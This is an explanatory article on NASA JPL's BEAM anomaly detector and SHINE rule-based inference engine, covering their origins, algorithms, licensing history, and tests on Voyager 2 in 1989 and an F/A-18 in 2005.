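# BEAM and SHINE: NASA JPL's tools for detecting and diagnosing spacecraft faults

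## What are BEAM and SHINE, and who built them?

BEAM (Beacon-based Exception Analysis for Multimissions) and SHINE (Spacecraft Health Inference Engine) are two programs for monitoring the health of spacecraft, aircraft and other complex machines. Engineers built both at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena, California, which the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) runs for NASA. BEAM learns how a machine's sensor signals normally vary together and flags departures from that pattern. SHINE applies rules from human experts to work out what state the machine is in or what has gone wrong. SHINE grew out of work on the Voyager 2 probe in the late 1980s, and BEAM out of work on the Saturn probe Cassini in the second half of the 1990s.

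### The monitoring problem

Operators cannot physically inspect a robotic spacecraft in flight, so they depend on telemetry, the measurements that the spacecraft records about itself and sends to them. Each measured quantity, such as a temperature or an oil pressure, is called a channel, or signal. Ground crews may face "hundreds or even thousands" of channels, according to Yang's Massachusetts Institute of Technology master's thesis about BEAM, *Advanced Prognosis and Health Management of Aircraft and Spacecraft Subsystems* (2000). Crews cannot follow every channel, so they watch the few they consider critical and neglect most of the others. After a serious failure, they search through all the channels.

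A radio signal takes up to 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, according to Popular Science's *The Curiosity rover and other spacecraft are learning to think for themselves*, and about four hours to arrive from Neptune. Operators therefore see a bad reading minutes or hours after the spacecraft sends it, and a command to correct the problem takes just as long to get there.

Monitoring Voyager 2, which left Earth in 1977 and flew past Neptune in August 1989, took a lot of labour. *SHARP*, a 1990 paper from JPL by Atkinson, James and Martin, reports that up to 40 real-time operators watched the spacecraft's ten subsystems day and night in critical periods, with further specialists on call. Operators of the radio link could spend two hours a day calculating the values they expected to receive, using printed listings and pocket calculators. For warnings, they relied on alarm limits,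 the upper and lower bounds of acceptable values on a channel. Engineers set these limits by hand, using the schedule of spacecraft activities, design information and rules of thumb gathered over years of flight.

The weak point was that the right limits depend on the machine's operating mode, a range of behaviour with its own normal values, such as engine startup or steady running. A pressure that is healthy in one mode may be a warning in another, so ideally the limits would change with the mode. But changing a limit on Voyager was so cumbersome that for many channels the engineers chose one range wide enough to cover every condition. A reading could then be wrong for the current mode and still raise no alarm.

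An anomaly is behaviour that departs from what is expected, whether or not anything is broken. A fault is a defect in hardware or software that can cause an anomaly. For example, a sudden drop in fuel pressure may be caused by a leaking valve, a bad sensor, or a manoeuvre that the monitoring software had no information about. Only the first two are faults. Detection means recognising that something is unusual, and diagnosis means finding the cause. Alarm limits provide a crude form of detection, but people still have to do the diagnosis.

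Those people were scarce. Atkinson and colleagues warned that diagnosis often needed specialists with years of experience on one subsystem, and that the mission lost their skills when they retired. JPL was also about to fly many more spacecraft at once. Galileo and Magellan had just left for Jupiter and Venus, others were to follow, and the laboratory planned to replace the separate mission teams with a single team for all of them. SHINE was based on the idea that a program storing the specialists' rules could ease both problems. But experts can write rules only for trouble they know how to recognise, so SHINE does little for the neglected channels, which is where BEAM's designers started.

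BEAM analyzes streams of measurements numerically to detect faults. SHINE complements it by applying symbolic rules to facts, so it can identify the machine's operating mode for BEAM and interpret what BEAM has flagged. *Fusing Symbolic and Numerical Diagnostic Computations* (NASA Tech Briefs, 2007) presented a programming language by Mark James of JPL for combining the two in one system. The stated aim was to detect "all or most events, with no or few false alarms". The published summary of the accompanying technical document presents "near-zero false alarms" and "100% detection" as already achieved, but gives no test results for either figure.

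### From STAR*TOOL to SHINE

James and David Atkinson created the earliest version of SHINE in the 1980s, according to *Artificial Intelligence Targets Advertising by Understanding User* (2016), an article in NASA Spinoff, the agency's publication about commercial uses of its technology. They belonged to JPL's artificial intelligence group and began with STAR*TOOL, a language for building expert systems, which are programs that use stored knowledge to imitate a specialist's judgement. James and Atkinson described STAR*TOOL in a JPL report of August 1988.

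The group then used STAR*TOOL to write SHARP (Spacecraft Health Automated Reasoning Prototype), a system for diagnosing problems in Voyager 2's radio link. Boyd Madsen supplied expert knowledge of Voyager telecommunications, and Denise Lawson and Harry Porta helped with development. A trained programmer had to turn such knowledge into diagnostic routines by hand, which Atkinson and colleagues called a bottleneck. About a month before the Neptune encounter, the team moved a workstation running SHARP into Voyager's operations area for a trial.

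SHARP was an application for one job, and SHINE is the reusable part, an inference engine, which is a program that draws conclusions by applying stored if-then rules to facts. The engine contains no information about any particular machine until somebody supplies the rules, so the same software can be used for a Voyager radio and later a jet engine. According to NASA Spinoff (2008), its designers wanted it to run in real time on limited hardware and to work with programs in conventional languages. James explained in the 2016 article that early spacecraft "had very little computational power".

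It is uncertain when the engine took the name SHINE. In 1990, Atkinson and colleagues referred to STAR*TOOL and SHARP but never to SHINE. NASA's later accounts use the newer name for the same events. The 2016 article, for example, credits SHINE with finding a problem on Voyager in 1989, while the engineers at the time credited SHARP. The 2008 article also expands SHARP's last letter as "Pilot" instead of "Prototype". These labels all belong to one line of development, but a single trial can appear under two names, so anyone counting missions could count it twice.

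### From Cassini to BEAM

BEAM came from another part of JPL, the UltraComputing Technologies research group. According to Yang, who gives the fullest account of its beginnings, the group started developing diagnostic tools in 1995, during the final phase of the Cassini project. It tested them on Cassini's attitude and articulation control subsystem, which keeps the spacecraft pointed correctly. That subsystem alone had more than 2,000 channels, from temperature readings to true-or-false variables. One of these tools developed into BEAM in the summer of 1998, under Ryan Mackey's supervision.

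The group wanted a single abstract measure of the whole system's condition, a smaller set of channels for people to follow, more errors detected with fewer false alarms, and easier diagnosis of faults that spread through a system. BEAM used every channel to pursue these goals. Many channels are physically linked and rise and fall together, so a change in their relations can reveal trouble even while each value stays within its own limits. In many of the experiments, Yang and the group did not know what the sensors measured and treated the channels as anonymous variables. BEAM can therefore detect a change without identifying what it means for the vehicle. In SHARP, by contrast, every diagnosis depended on what a Voyager engineer knew.

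In March 2002, NASA Tech Briefs, a magazine in which the agency describes inventions to industry, presented work by Sandeep Gulati and Mackey on BEAM's original formulation. The article covered the component that compares signals with one another. According to the article, JPL had applied this component to systems with 6 to 1,600 measured quantities. A second article on their work, in September, described the other parts of the method, including one that examines single signals and one that condenses the results into a short report for the ground.

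Mackey, James, Han Park and Michail Zak then extended the design as a larger team. *Integrated Formulation of Beacon-Based Exception Analysis for Multimissions* (Mackey, James and colleagues, 2003) added simplified physical models of the machine, statistical models of individual signals, symbolic reasoning about commands and operating modes, and an expert system to report the results. James, who made SHINE, was now working on BEAM as well. The same four had already published a paper on the method, *BEAM* (Mackey, James and colleagues, 2001), so the sequence was less tidy than the dates of the magazine articles suggest. They share credit in the publications, with no indication of who devised which component.

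Raffi Tikidjian worked on the later, practical stage. With Mackey, James and David Wang, he wrote the version of BEAM that JPL tested in flight on an F/A-18 jet, according to NASA Tech Briefs in 2006. Two years later, James, Mackey and Tikidjian produced an extension of SHINE that let engineers change part of a running set of rules without stopping the program. *SHINE Virtual Machine Model for In-Flight Updates of Critical Mission Software* (NASA Tech Briefs, 2008) says the extension could make it possible to merge BEAM and SHINE completely into one application.

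### What the "beacon" is

In spacecraft operations, a beacon is a short status signal sent in place of full telemetry. JPL engineers came up with the idea around 1995 to save money and antenna time, because most of the telemetry that staff downloaded and studied showed only that nothing was wrong. They prepared an experiment for Deep Space 1, a technology-testing probe that launched in October 1998. Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues describe its four radio tones in *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations*. "Nominal" meant that nobody needed to download engineering data. "Interesting" meant that staff should make contact when convenient, "important" that they should do so within a certain time, and "urgent" that the spacecraft had an emergency it could not resolve alone. If contact was needed, the spacecraft would then send a summary of events since the last session. Because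 a tone carries so little information, a smaller antenna than usual can pick it up.

The scheme requires the spacecraft to judge its own condition, and BEAM's designers had this task in mind. NASA Tech Briefs explained in its September 2002 overview that BEAM would identify anomalies on board, removing the need to transmit large quantities of sensor data. Deep Space 1 ran different software, which compared readings with alarm limits for the current activity and could also use limits that a neural network had learned from normal data. The word "beacon" in both names reflects a shared approach to operations, but the tone experiment did not test BEAM.

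What the rest of the acronym stands for has varied. Yang's thesis uses "Beacon Exception Analysis for Maintenance" in its abstract and "Beacon Exception Analysis Method" in its first chapter. JPL settled on "Beacon-based Exception Analysis for Multimissions". An "exception" is a departure from the normal course of events, and "multimissions" refers to the hope that one program would serve many spacecraft.

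### Ownership and present status

Caltech chose to keep title to BEAM under Public Law 96-517, a 1980 law that lets American contractors own inventions they make with federal money. Its patent, US 7,080,290, is titled *Exception analysis for multimissions* (2006) and lists James, Mackey, Park and Zak as the inventors. The first claim covers the combination of fitting sensor data to a partial physical model, predicting the system's states from commands and status variables, picking out suspect signals statistically and forecasting faults. Comparing channels with one another, which was central to the original BEAM, appears only in later claims. The patent has almost certainly expired, even allowing for extensions to make up for delays at the patent office. Caltech filed its provisional application in March 2001, the full application had to follow within a year, and an American patent normally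 lasts twenty years from the full application.

SHINE reached the market first. Caltech licensed it to a small company, Arroyo Sciences, in exchange for shares. VIASPACE (2005), a Pasadena company that commercialised space and defence technology, disclosed the deal when it bought those shares and became Arroyo's sole owner. The next licence, which VIASPACE (2006) announced that March, was exclusive for listed fields such as explosive detection, maritime security and transportation. In the announcement, VIASPACE gave SHINE's speed as over 200,000 million rules per second on a desktop processor. James later gave NASA Spinoff a figure of 100 to 300 million, roughly a thousand times lower, so VIASPACE's figure is probably an error. In 2007 VIASPACE also licensed an editor for writing SHINE's rules.

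By 2013 Beyond Limits, a Californian start-up, had licensed SHINE, which it wanted to use to target online advertisements. It also licensed Hunter, a language-understanding program by James, and two patents that NASA Spinoff does not identify. It is unclear how VIASPACE's exclusive rights ended. The agreement with Beyond Limits entitled NASA to any improvements the company made, and James, then still at JPL, said in the 2016 article that the company's upgrades let JPL solve more complex problems.

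James later became the company's chief technology officer. Beyond Limits' *Cognitive Reasoning Engine* (2020), a promotional white paper, claims exclusive licences to 70 JPL technologies and says that James "owns two patents" for BEAM. This is wrong for at least US 7,080,290, whose patent record names Caltech as the owner and James as one of four inventors. The paper promotes LUMINAI, a reasoning engine that the company says it developed itself. It is not publicly known whether LUMINAI contains any of SHINE's code. Beyond Limits was still in business in May 2024, when its chief executive received an award from the accounting firm Ernst & Young.

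No public evidence shows that JPL maintains or uses either program today. The 2016 article is the latest evidence from NASA that anyone there was working with SHINE, and it doesn't discuss BEAM. Earlier statements about current use should also be read carefully. In 2008, NASA Spinoff listed SHINE's "ongoing" applications at the agency, but one of its two examples was Voyager's encounter with Neptune, which had happened nineteen years earlier.

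## How do BEAM and SHINE work?

The first version of BEAM only compared each moment's data with the data from the moment before, so it did not need to learn from recordings of a healthy machine. Later versions kept part of that calculation.

### BEAM's first algorithm

The algorithm in Yang's thesis measures how closely each pair of channels moves together, using a correlation that runs from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (exact proportion). Yang drops the sign, so two channels that move in exact proportion but in opposite directions also score 1. For N channels, the correlations form an N-by-N correlation matrix, C.

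Each time a new sample arrives, with one reading from every channel, the program takes these steps:

1. It updates C. The program keeps a running total K of the products of the channels' readings and a list m of their averages. After t samples, the covariance matrix is R = K/(t − 1) − m mᵀ × t/(t − 1), and each correlation is Cij = |Rij| / √(Rii × Rjj). Adding the newest products to K is enough, so the program never has to go back through old readings.
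2. It subtracts the previous matrix from the new one: D = C(t+1) − C(t).
3. It reduces D to a single number, the average size of the changes: γ = Σ|Dij| / N².
4. It compares γ with a threshold of 3σ. Despite the symbol, σ is not a standard deviation. It is a running average of recent values of γ, taken over roughly the latter half of the samples since the last restart.
5. If γ exceeds 3σ, the program signals a "system-wide event", discards all earlier data and starts again.

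The restart keeps old data from hiding new relations. Suppose two channels are unrelated for 1,000 samples and then become tightly linked. Without a restart, the first 1,000 samples would keep the channels' calculated correlation low long after the change.

After an event, the program also estimates how much each channel contributed. It adds up the changes in the channel's row of D and divides the sum by the total of all changes in the matrix. Every change involves two channels, so no channel can score above 50%. As written, Yang's formula would let a rise and a fall in the same row cancel out, but the program listing takes absolute values before adding.

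An invented example with three channels shows the arithmetic:

| Pair of channels | Correlation before | Correlation after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |

Each pair appears twice in the matrix, so the absolute changes add up to 1.2, and γ = 1.2/9 ≈ 0.133. If σ is 0.02, the threshold is 0.06, so the program signals an event. Channel 1 contributes 50% of the total change, and channels 2 and 3 contribute 25% each. An engineer would look at channel 1 first, because its correlations with channels 2 and 3 have both weakened, while the correlation between channels 2 and 3 is unchanged. This example exaggerates the drop for clarity. After a long quiet period, one sample hardly changes a correlation, but σ is also smaller by then, so a much smaller shift can trigger an event.

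The program must also collect some samples after a restart before it starts checking for faults. By convention, a reliable correlation matrix needs at least as many samples as there are channels, but the program could not detect faults while it collected that many. Yang set this buffer at only three samples. Early correlations are therefore unreliable and γ swings widely, but the swings also raise σ, and Yang relied on the higher threshold to prevent false alarms.

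### The rocket engine benchmark

Yang tested the algorithm on data from Rocketdyne, which was developing the engine for NASA's X-33, an experimental reusable launch vehicle. Rocketdyne had fired part of the engine, the power pack assembly, for 36 seconds, and the data covered 47 seconds on 323 channels, each read 100 times a second. For comparison, Yang applied principal component analysis, a standard method that combines many channels into a few variables that capture as much of the variation as possible. Yang tracked the seven most important variables and counted an event whenever one jumped by more than a set amount.

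BEAM found eight events. Principal component analysis found six of them, missing those at 2.05 and 38.01 seconds. When Yang lowered its thresholds to catch these two, it also reported events that the test documents could not explain, such as one at 25.44 seconds. The two methods mostly identified the same channels. For the event at 6.33 seconds, eight of BEAM's ten most important channels were also in the top ten from principal component analysis, and Yang found similar overlap for the other seven events.

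The short buffer also mattered in the benchmark. Waiting for 323 samples would have left BEAM unable to detect events for 3.2 seconds at the start and after every event, and five of the eight events fell within those periods.

This favourable result comes from a single dataset, and Yang had set the rival method's thresholds by hand. Different thresholds or a different number of variables might have changed the score. Yang also admitted that BEAM did not yet have a proper method for setting its threshold and that the buffer needed a more robust rule. The principal component calculations took hours, but Yang did not test the real-time versions that already existed, so the thesis does not show which method is faster.

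Yang counted any system-wide change as an event, whether planned or caused by a failure, so the eight events were not all faults. All eight occurred in the first seven seconds or after the 34th, which suggests that BEAM was mostly detecting the engine's startup and shutdown. The benchmark is evidence that BEAM detects changes of operating mode, but it provides little evidence that BEAM detects faults.

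### Comparing the machine with a stored pattern

A detector that compares each sample with the last cannot distinguish a planned change from a failure, and it can miss a slow drift. If a relation weakens by the same small amount with every sample, γ stays close to its running average and never reaches three times that value.

James, Mackey and colleagues (2003) addressed both in *Real-Time Spatio-Temporal Coherence Estimation for Autonomous Mode Identification and Invariance Tracking*, an earlier BEAM patent than the one in the previous section. They kept the sample-to-sample comparison, but only to find the boundaries between operating modes. Within a mode, successive samples should change the matrix less and less. If the changes stop shrinking, the machine has probably entered a new mode and the calculation must restart. To find anomalies within a mode, the detector compares the current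 matrix with a stored one calculated from normal data.

The patent also replaced ordinary correlation with a "coherence coefficient", the absolute covariance of two channels divided by the larger of their two variances. Ordinary correlation becomes unreliable when one channel in a pair barely varies, because it then involves dividing by a number close to zero. The new coefficient gives such pairs a low score. For example, if one channel's standard deviation is ten times the other's and their correlation is 0.8, their coherence coefficient is only 0.08.

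By 2005, comparison with stored matrices was central to BEAM. *Integrated System Health Management (ISHM) Technology Demonstration Project* (Mackey and Iverson, 2005) describes the version that flew on the F/A-18. This coherence-based detector held one normal matrix for each operating mode, along with a second table recording how repeatable the relation between each pair of signals had been in the training data. It used this table to give less weight to pairs that vary a lot even in a healthy machine.

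In the invented example, the drop in channel 1's correlations might have come from a change of throttle. The first algorithm would signal an event whatever the cause. The later one would select the stored matrix for the new throttle setting and report nothing unusual if that matrix also had values near 0.60 and 0.50. If the mode had not changed, the same readings would be suspicious.

The detector reports an overall anomaly flag, a flag for each channel, and each channel's distance from normal on a scale from 0 to 1. This distance is the average difference between the channel's current and expected relations with every other channel. Mackey and Iverson treated values above 0.3 as significantly unusual and values above 0.5 as a strong anomaly. If the "before" column of the example held the stored values for the current mode, channel 1 would have a distance of 0.30, equal to the first threshold,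 and the other two channels would have 0.15. When there is too little data to decide, the overall flag stays off.

Training is mostly automatic. A modified detector runs through recordings of normal operation and saves the matrices instead of checking them for anomalies. Users can then adjust its sensitivity, accepting more false alarms in return for fewer missed anomalies, or the reverse. The difficult part is collecting recordings that cover every major mode and making sure they contain no faults. Healthy behaviour that is absent from the recordings will look anomalous. James and colleagues proposed that BEAM should save such cases for people to classify, then learn from the ones they judged normal.

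The matrix has an entry for every pair of channels, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of channels. Mackey and Iverson estimated that BEAM would run about four times as fast on the 13 signals from one F/A-18 engine as on the 26 signals from both. The computation is manageable for a moderate number of channels; according to James and colleagues, a single 200 MHz flight processor handled 240 sensors in real time at 200 samples a second. A system with 1,600 sensors has about 44 times as many pairs. For very large systems, James and colleagues suggested dividing the machine into subsystems and analysing each separately, although BEAM would then no longer compare channels in different subsystems.

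### Watching single channels

Some faults affect only one channel, or pass too quickly to alter statistics gathered over a long period. BEAM has a second detector for these, the Dynamical Invariant Anomaly Detector (DIAD), which examines how a single signal depends on its own past. After removing long-term trends and regular cycles, it fits an autoregressive model, an equation that predicts each reading from earlier ones:

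x(t) = a₁x(t − 1) + a₂x(t − 2) + … + aₙx(t − n) + noise

DIAD estimates the coefficients a₁ to aₙ from recent data and compares them with the normal range for the current mode. The coefficients describe how the signal behaves, regardless of its level. In a model with only one coefficient, a disturbance takes about seven samples to fade by half if a₁ is 0.9, but only one sample if a₁ falls to 0.5. The average reading could be the same in both cases, so an alarm limit might miss this change in how the machine responds. DIAD also uses a small neural network to find more complicated patterns in what the equation leaves unexplained, and it analyzes the noise separately.

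The coherence-based detector works best when the machine runs steadily for a long time. Mackey and Iverson describe its usual companion, DIAD, as highly sensitive to brief changes but vulnerable to slow drift. DIAD can monitor a sensor that has no related channels, but it often misses faults that arise from the interaction of several parts and don't show clearly on any one sensor. Mackey and Iverson warned against combining the detectors by a simple vote, because that would make the system less sensitive or raise more false alarms. BEAM instead uses rules about the machine's state to weigh their results.

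Zak, Park and James tried DIAD on sensor data from ground firings of the Space Shuttle's main engine, which analysts had spent many hours reviewing by hand. They trained it on normal firings. According to NASA Tech Briefs' *Analysis of SSEM Sensor Data Using BEAM* (2004), DIAD found all the major anomalies, including blade failures, frozen sense lines (the tubes that carry pressure to a sensor) and deactivated sensors. It was particularly sensitive to faulty sensors and unexpected transients. An ordinary workstation finished the analysis in seconds, no longer than the firing had lasted. The article doesn't give the number of firings or false alarms, so it is unclear how far an analyst could rely on DIAD.

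### Physical models, forecasts and reports

Engineers can add a physical model of the machine to BEAM. James and colleagues called this a "gray box" because it contains only part of the physics. In a turbine, for example, theory predicts well how torque changes the rotor's speed, but friction and heat losses are harder to calculate. BEAM subtracts the predictable part from the sensor readings and passes the remainder to the detectors. A fault should stand out more clearly in this remainder. Engineers can reuse a simplified model from the machine's design, but they have to adapt it and check it against real data. A bad model could make the whole method unstable, in which case BEAM would have to work from the signals alone.

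Other optional parts of BEAM predict problems. One projects a channel's recent behaviour into many possible futures and estimates when it might cross a critical limit. If the probability of crossing the limit soon is high enough, say 99%, BEAM issues a warning. Another tracks small deviations over many runs of the machine, because wear may never cause a large enough deviation in a single run to count as an anomaly.

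Finally, an interpretation layer merges the findings into one report for operators or for the spacecraft's own recovery software. It groups related signals into episodes and tries to separate the probable source from its side effects. The F/A-18 carried a minimal version of BEAM, with the coherence-based detector, rules to set the operating mode, and an interpretation layer that mainly recorded results. This version had neither DIAD nor a physical model, so the flights could not test the full design.

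### SHINE's rules

SHINE's rules work on statements such as "the antenna is pointing correctly". Two invented rules for a spacecraft radio might be:

- If the received signal is weak and the antenna is pointing correctly, then the transmitter is suspect.
- If the transmitter is suspect and its temperature is high, then the transmitter may be overheating.

An inference engine can use these rules in two directions. The consultancy Greg Stanley and Associates explains that forward inference, or forward chaining, starts with the data and works towards conclusions. For example, a weak signal and a correctly pointed antenna satisfy the first rule, which adds the fact that the transmitter is suspect. That fact and a high temperature reading then satisfy the second rule. This method suits continuous monitoring. Backward inference starts from a possible conclusion, such as overheating, and looks for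 facts that would support it, which suits answering a specific question. SHINE supports both methods, according to NASA Tech Briefs.

SHINE compiles its rules before running them into a compact program that the computer can execute directly, whereas a conventional engine reads and interprets its rules repeatedly as it runs. James told NASA Spinoff about a test in which SHINE executed 100 to 300 million rules a second using only 20 to 30 kilobytes of memory. CLIPS, another NASA tool for building expert systems, executed about 40,000 a second in 20 megabytes with the same rules. That would make SHINE at least 2,500 times faster, but the figures come from its own developer, and the article does not describe the rules or the computer.

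The order of the rules also affects speed. If the engine reads the overheating rule before the transmitter rule, it lacks the fact it needs and must go through the list again. James devised a method for sorting rules to avoid this. NASA Tech Briefs' *Algorithm Optimally Orders Forward-Chaining Inference Rules* reports that the method significantly reduced the number of cycles in SHINE, even for a set of rules that people had thought was already in order.

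### SHARP, a complete diagnostic system

SHINE grew out of SHARP, a Voyager system in which a chain of such rules could lead from a reading to a diagnosis. Atkinson and colleagues divided this process into four stages.

The first stage checks whether a reading is abnormal. An expert had set alarm limits on every channel for each of 39 spacecraft states, instead of the single wide range that Voyager's operators often used. When a reading arrives, SHARP checks the schedule for what the spacecraft should be doing, confirms this from the telemetry and looks up the limits for that state. A reading outside those limits raises a "soft" alarm as a warning, or a "hard" alarm if failure may be imminent. The expert could also replace a pair of limits with a small calculation, for example to detect a trend.

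Next, a fault classifier roughly identifies the type of problem, such as a possible fault in the spacecraft's receiver or a mismatch between the settings on the spacecraft and on the ground. The evidence often fits more than one explanation, so SHARP investigates several at once.

SHARP used about 40 "mini-experts" for detailed diagnosis, each a routine that covered one fault or one family of faults. Some worked alone, while others could look beyond their own area and call other mini-experts for related problems, exchanging findings through shared memory called a blackboard. SHARP kept each line of reasoning separate, so it could consider one hypothesis in which the receiver had failed and another in which it was working. It also compiled the mini-experts into ordinary program code before running them, as SHINE later did with its rules. SHARP produced a diagnosis about 1/200 of a second after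 the abnormal data arrived.

Finally, a hypothesis combiner merges related explanations and removes duplicates. If conflicting explanations remain, SHARP shows the operator all of them, each with its own recovery recommendation. The operator makes the final decision in ambiguous cases because they may know something missing from the rules.

SHARP could make about 60 diagnoses that required the mini-experts and report another 20 problems directly. The team's Voyager expert estimated that it covered about 80% of the known types of fault in the spacecraft's telecommunications. Atkinson and colleagues expected SHARP to notice that something was abnormal when a new type of fault occurred, but they acknowledged that it could not diagnose the fault, a gap that BEAM's detectors fill.

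### How SHINE serves BEAM

Inside BEAM, SHINE runs the Symbolic Data Model, which applies rules to commands, switch positions and other status information. The model can report some faults itself, such as two status indicators that contradict each other. It also gives the detectors the machine's current operating mode, so that they use the right stored values.

On the F/A-18, SHINE worked out each engine's mode from the throttle position, the rotor speed and the aircraft's speed. The modes included "off", "startup" and eight for normal running, which depended on whether the afterburner was on, whether the aircraft was flying above Mach 0.8 (80% of the speed of sound), and whether the engine was steady or changing power. A change in power began when the throttle moved by one degree or more, and ended when the speed of the low-pressure rotor had stayed within a band of 500 revolutions per minute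 for five seconds. SHINE also removed false spikes from the sensor data before the detector received it.

The engineers began distinguishing between steady and changing power after finding that their first set of modes was too coarse. When an engine runs steadily, most of the variation in its readings is sensor noise and the channels show little relation to one another, but they move together strongly when the engine speeds up or slows down. A single stored matrix for both conditions needed such wide margins that the detector became insensitive.

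Each additional mode takes up only about 5.4 kilobytes of memory, enough for two 26-by-26 tables of four-byte numbers, and doesn't slow the calculation. But each mode needs its own training data, so Mackey and Iverson advised using the fewest that would give the required performance. Whenever the engineers changed the mode rules, they also had to recalculate BEAM's stored matrices, because each matrix is only valid for the mode in which it was learned. If SHINE identifies the wrong mode, BEAM may flag a healthy engine or overlook a faulty one.

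## Which missions tried them, and what did the trials show?

Two trials have detailed published reports by the engineers who ran them. In 1989, SHARP, the forerunner of SHINE, monitored Voyager 2's radio link from the ground. In 2005, BEAM and SHINE flew together on an F/A-18 jet. NASA's claims about other missions come mostly from a few lines in a 2008 magazine article.

### Voyager 2 at Neptune, 1989

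Voyager staff tried SHARP for about 480 hours around the Neptune encounter (Atkinson, Doyle and colleagues, 1990, *Spacecraft Health Automated Reasoning Prototype (SHARP)*). The program only advised the operators. Connections to other Voyager systems were tightly restricted, so the team fed it telemetry through a printer port and loaded schedules and predictions from tape.

SHARP was most useful when Voyager's science data contained too many errors. Staff used its graphs to identify the problem and measure its size, then traced it, partly through manual troubleshooting, to an interface unit in the ground computers that captured the data. They replaced the unit, and SHARP helped confirm that the repair had worked. The whole process took hours. Atkinson and colleagues thought that operators without SHARP could have needed days or weeks, and that the problem could have become more serious during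 the encounter. But by their account, people found the fault with the help of SHARP's displays, so the episode is weak evidence for the automatic diagnosis that SHINE inherited.

SHARP also detected when a ground antenna drifted off target. As an antenna tracks a spacecraft, it can sweep in a small circle around the expected position, so a pointing error makes the received signal rise and fall with each sweep. SHARP looked for this pattern with a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-Mission Planetary Operations*, by Atkinson, Lawson and James, gives the sample size as 64 readings and reports that operators could take hours to detect and correct such drift. During the encounter, SHARP detected it in seconds. But JPL's operators had never been able to spot drift this early and had no procedure for warning the antenna station, which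 might be on another continent, so the drift continued until the station's own staff noticed it.

In at least one case, SHARP wrongly warned that the radio signal was being lost because of the antenna's pointing. Voyager was carrying out a manoeuvre that was missing from SHARP's rules. Atkinson and colleagues judged the alarms "generally" correct but did not publish a count of right and wrong ones.

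The encounter went so smoothly that the diagnostic system, in its developers' words, "did not get a strenuous operational test". They had tested it more thoroughly in the laboratory, using simulations of past and invented problems, but gave no success rate for those tests either. During the trial, the diagnostic software spent most of its time waiting for data, but the workstation's operating system updated the displays too slowly for regular use, so the developers decided to rewrite the interface.

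### The transponder claim

NASA Spinoff gave a more dramatic account in 2008, in which SHINE detected a failing transponder (a combined radio receiver and transmitter) 12 hours before the encounter and long before a person could have noticed. The article credits SHINE with preventing "the possible loss of the entire mission".

The engineers' accounts from 1990 do not support this. Atkinson and colleagues wrote that SHARP had no chance "to make any really dramatic diagnoses". They mention only two problems in Voyager's own radio equipment, both non-critical: one with the receiver's gain control and one with the temperature of a travelling wave tube, which amplifies the outgoing signal. Atkinson, Doyle and colleagues name the science data error as the one problem that SHARP helped to solve. The abstract of JPL's companion volume, *A report on SHARP and the Voyager Neptune encounter*, describes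 the exercise as a "proof-of-capability demonstration" for ground-based monitoring and does not mention a transponder.

The 1990 accounts are more credible. The people who ran the trial, including James, wrote them within a year of it, and they were trying to win over other missions. They had no obvious reason to leave out a rescue of Voyager, which would have been their best argument. NASA Spinoff doesn't give a source for the later story, which may be an exaggerated memory of the minor radio problems or of the faulty ground unit.

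### The F/A-18 flights, 2005

Sixteen years later, NASA tested BEAM and SHINE on a fighter jet. According to Mackey and Iverson, a lack of flight experience was keeping health-monitoring software off new spacecraft. The jet was a cheap substitute for spaceflight, at about $8,000 a flight compared with an estimated $100,000 for a sounding rocket, a small rocket that carries experiments briefly into space. JPL worked with two other NASA centres, Ames and Dryden, on the six-month project, which cost $700,000.

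The aircraft was already flying for other purposes, such as pilot practice, sonic boom research and escorting other aircraft. The engineers installed a small computer in an equipment bay to run SHINE and the minimal version of BEAM on 26 engine signals.

IMS (Inductive Monitoring System), an anomaly detector from Ames, ran on the same computer. It groups past normal readings into clusters and measures how far each new set of readings is from the closest cluster. It scores the engine's inputs, such as throttle position and altitude, separately from the engine's response. An unusual response to normal inputs suggests a problem. If the inputs are unusual too, the training data may not cover those conditions.

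The computer flew 25 times between 2 August and 1 November, for about 60 hours in total. A hardware fault caused some data loss on two flights.

The trial's major limitation was that it could not measure how many real faults BEAM would catch. Pilots could shut an engine down, but they could not create smaller engine faults in flight, and the well-maintained aircraft developed none that mechanics would have recorded. No cockpit alarm went off either. The flights could still show whether BEAM avoided false alarms on a healthy aircraft and whether it detected unusual behaviour.

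### Training BEAM on real flights

The engineers first trained BEAM on data from Dryden's F/A-18 simulator. They had added noise to several simulated signals to make them more realistic, but the real engines still behaved in ways the simulator did not reproduce. As a result, on the first flight, BEAM reported several persistent anomalies in engines that were working normally.

They then retrained it on all of that first flight, about 36 minutes of engine operation. This removed the false alarms but left BEAM too insensitive. The third model used the same recording, with the finer modes that separated steady running from changes in power. Mackey and Iverson reported a marked improvement but did not publish a false-alarm rate for any of the three models.

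The simulator helped the engineers test the software and its connections, but BEAM could not learn from it how a healthy F/A-18 engine behaves. Even the third model was trained on only a short period of changing power, and it was less accurate when power was changing.

### What BEAM found in the engines

BEAM's on/off anomaly flags tripped only occasionally, usually at the peak of an episode. The engineers learned more by examining the channel distances after landing. These often showed a much longer disturbance around each peak.

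The most common anomaly appeared in about half the flights and affected the speeds of the low-pressure and high-pressure rotors in both engines. The engineers examined the raw data and traced the anomaly at least partly to longer delays between the two rotor speeds in each engine, and between the throttle and both speeds. IMS detected the same conditions.

The cause of the delay is unknown. It came and went between flights, which seemed to rule out wear or gradual damage to a bearing. It was usually stronger towards the end of a flight, so Mackey and Iverson suspected heating, contamination or falling fuel or oil levels. They thought the delay was probably not a safety problem. Poor training may have contributed to the anomaly, which showed most clearly when power was changing, a condition with little training data. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the anomaly was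 absent from many flights and a second detector also found it.

A rarer anomaly appeared in the right engine's exhaust temperature. On flight 17, that signal's channel distance rose sharply four times, each time as the engine changed power after running hard. The raw readings contained high, unusually sudden jumps at those moments. The same thing happened on flight 19 but on no other flight the engineers had examined. The left engine's exhaust temperature was unaffected, and the only other signal that might have been related was the speed of a rotor in the left engine. A faulty sensor could produce such a pattern, but Mackey and Iverson did not identify a cause.

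The strongest anomaly came on flight 8, when the fuel flow to both engines was abnormal. The rotor delay also occurred on that flight. Mackey and Iverson classed the fuel-flow anomaly as an operating mode they had not anticipated.

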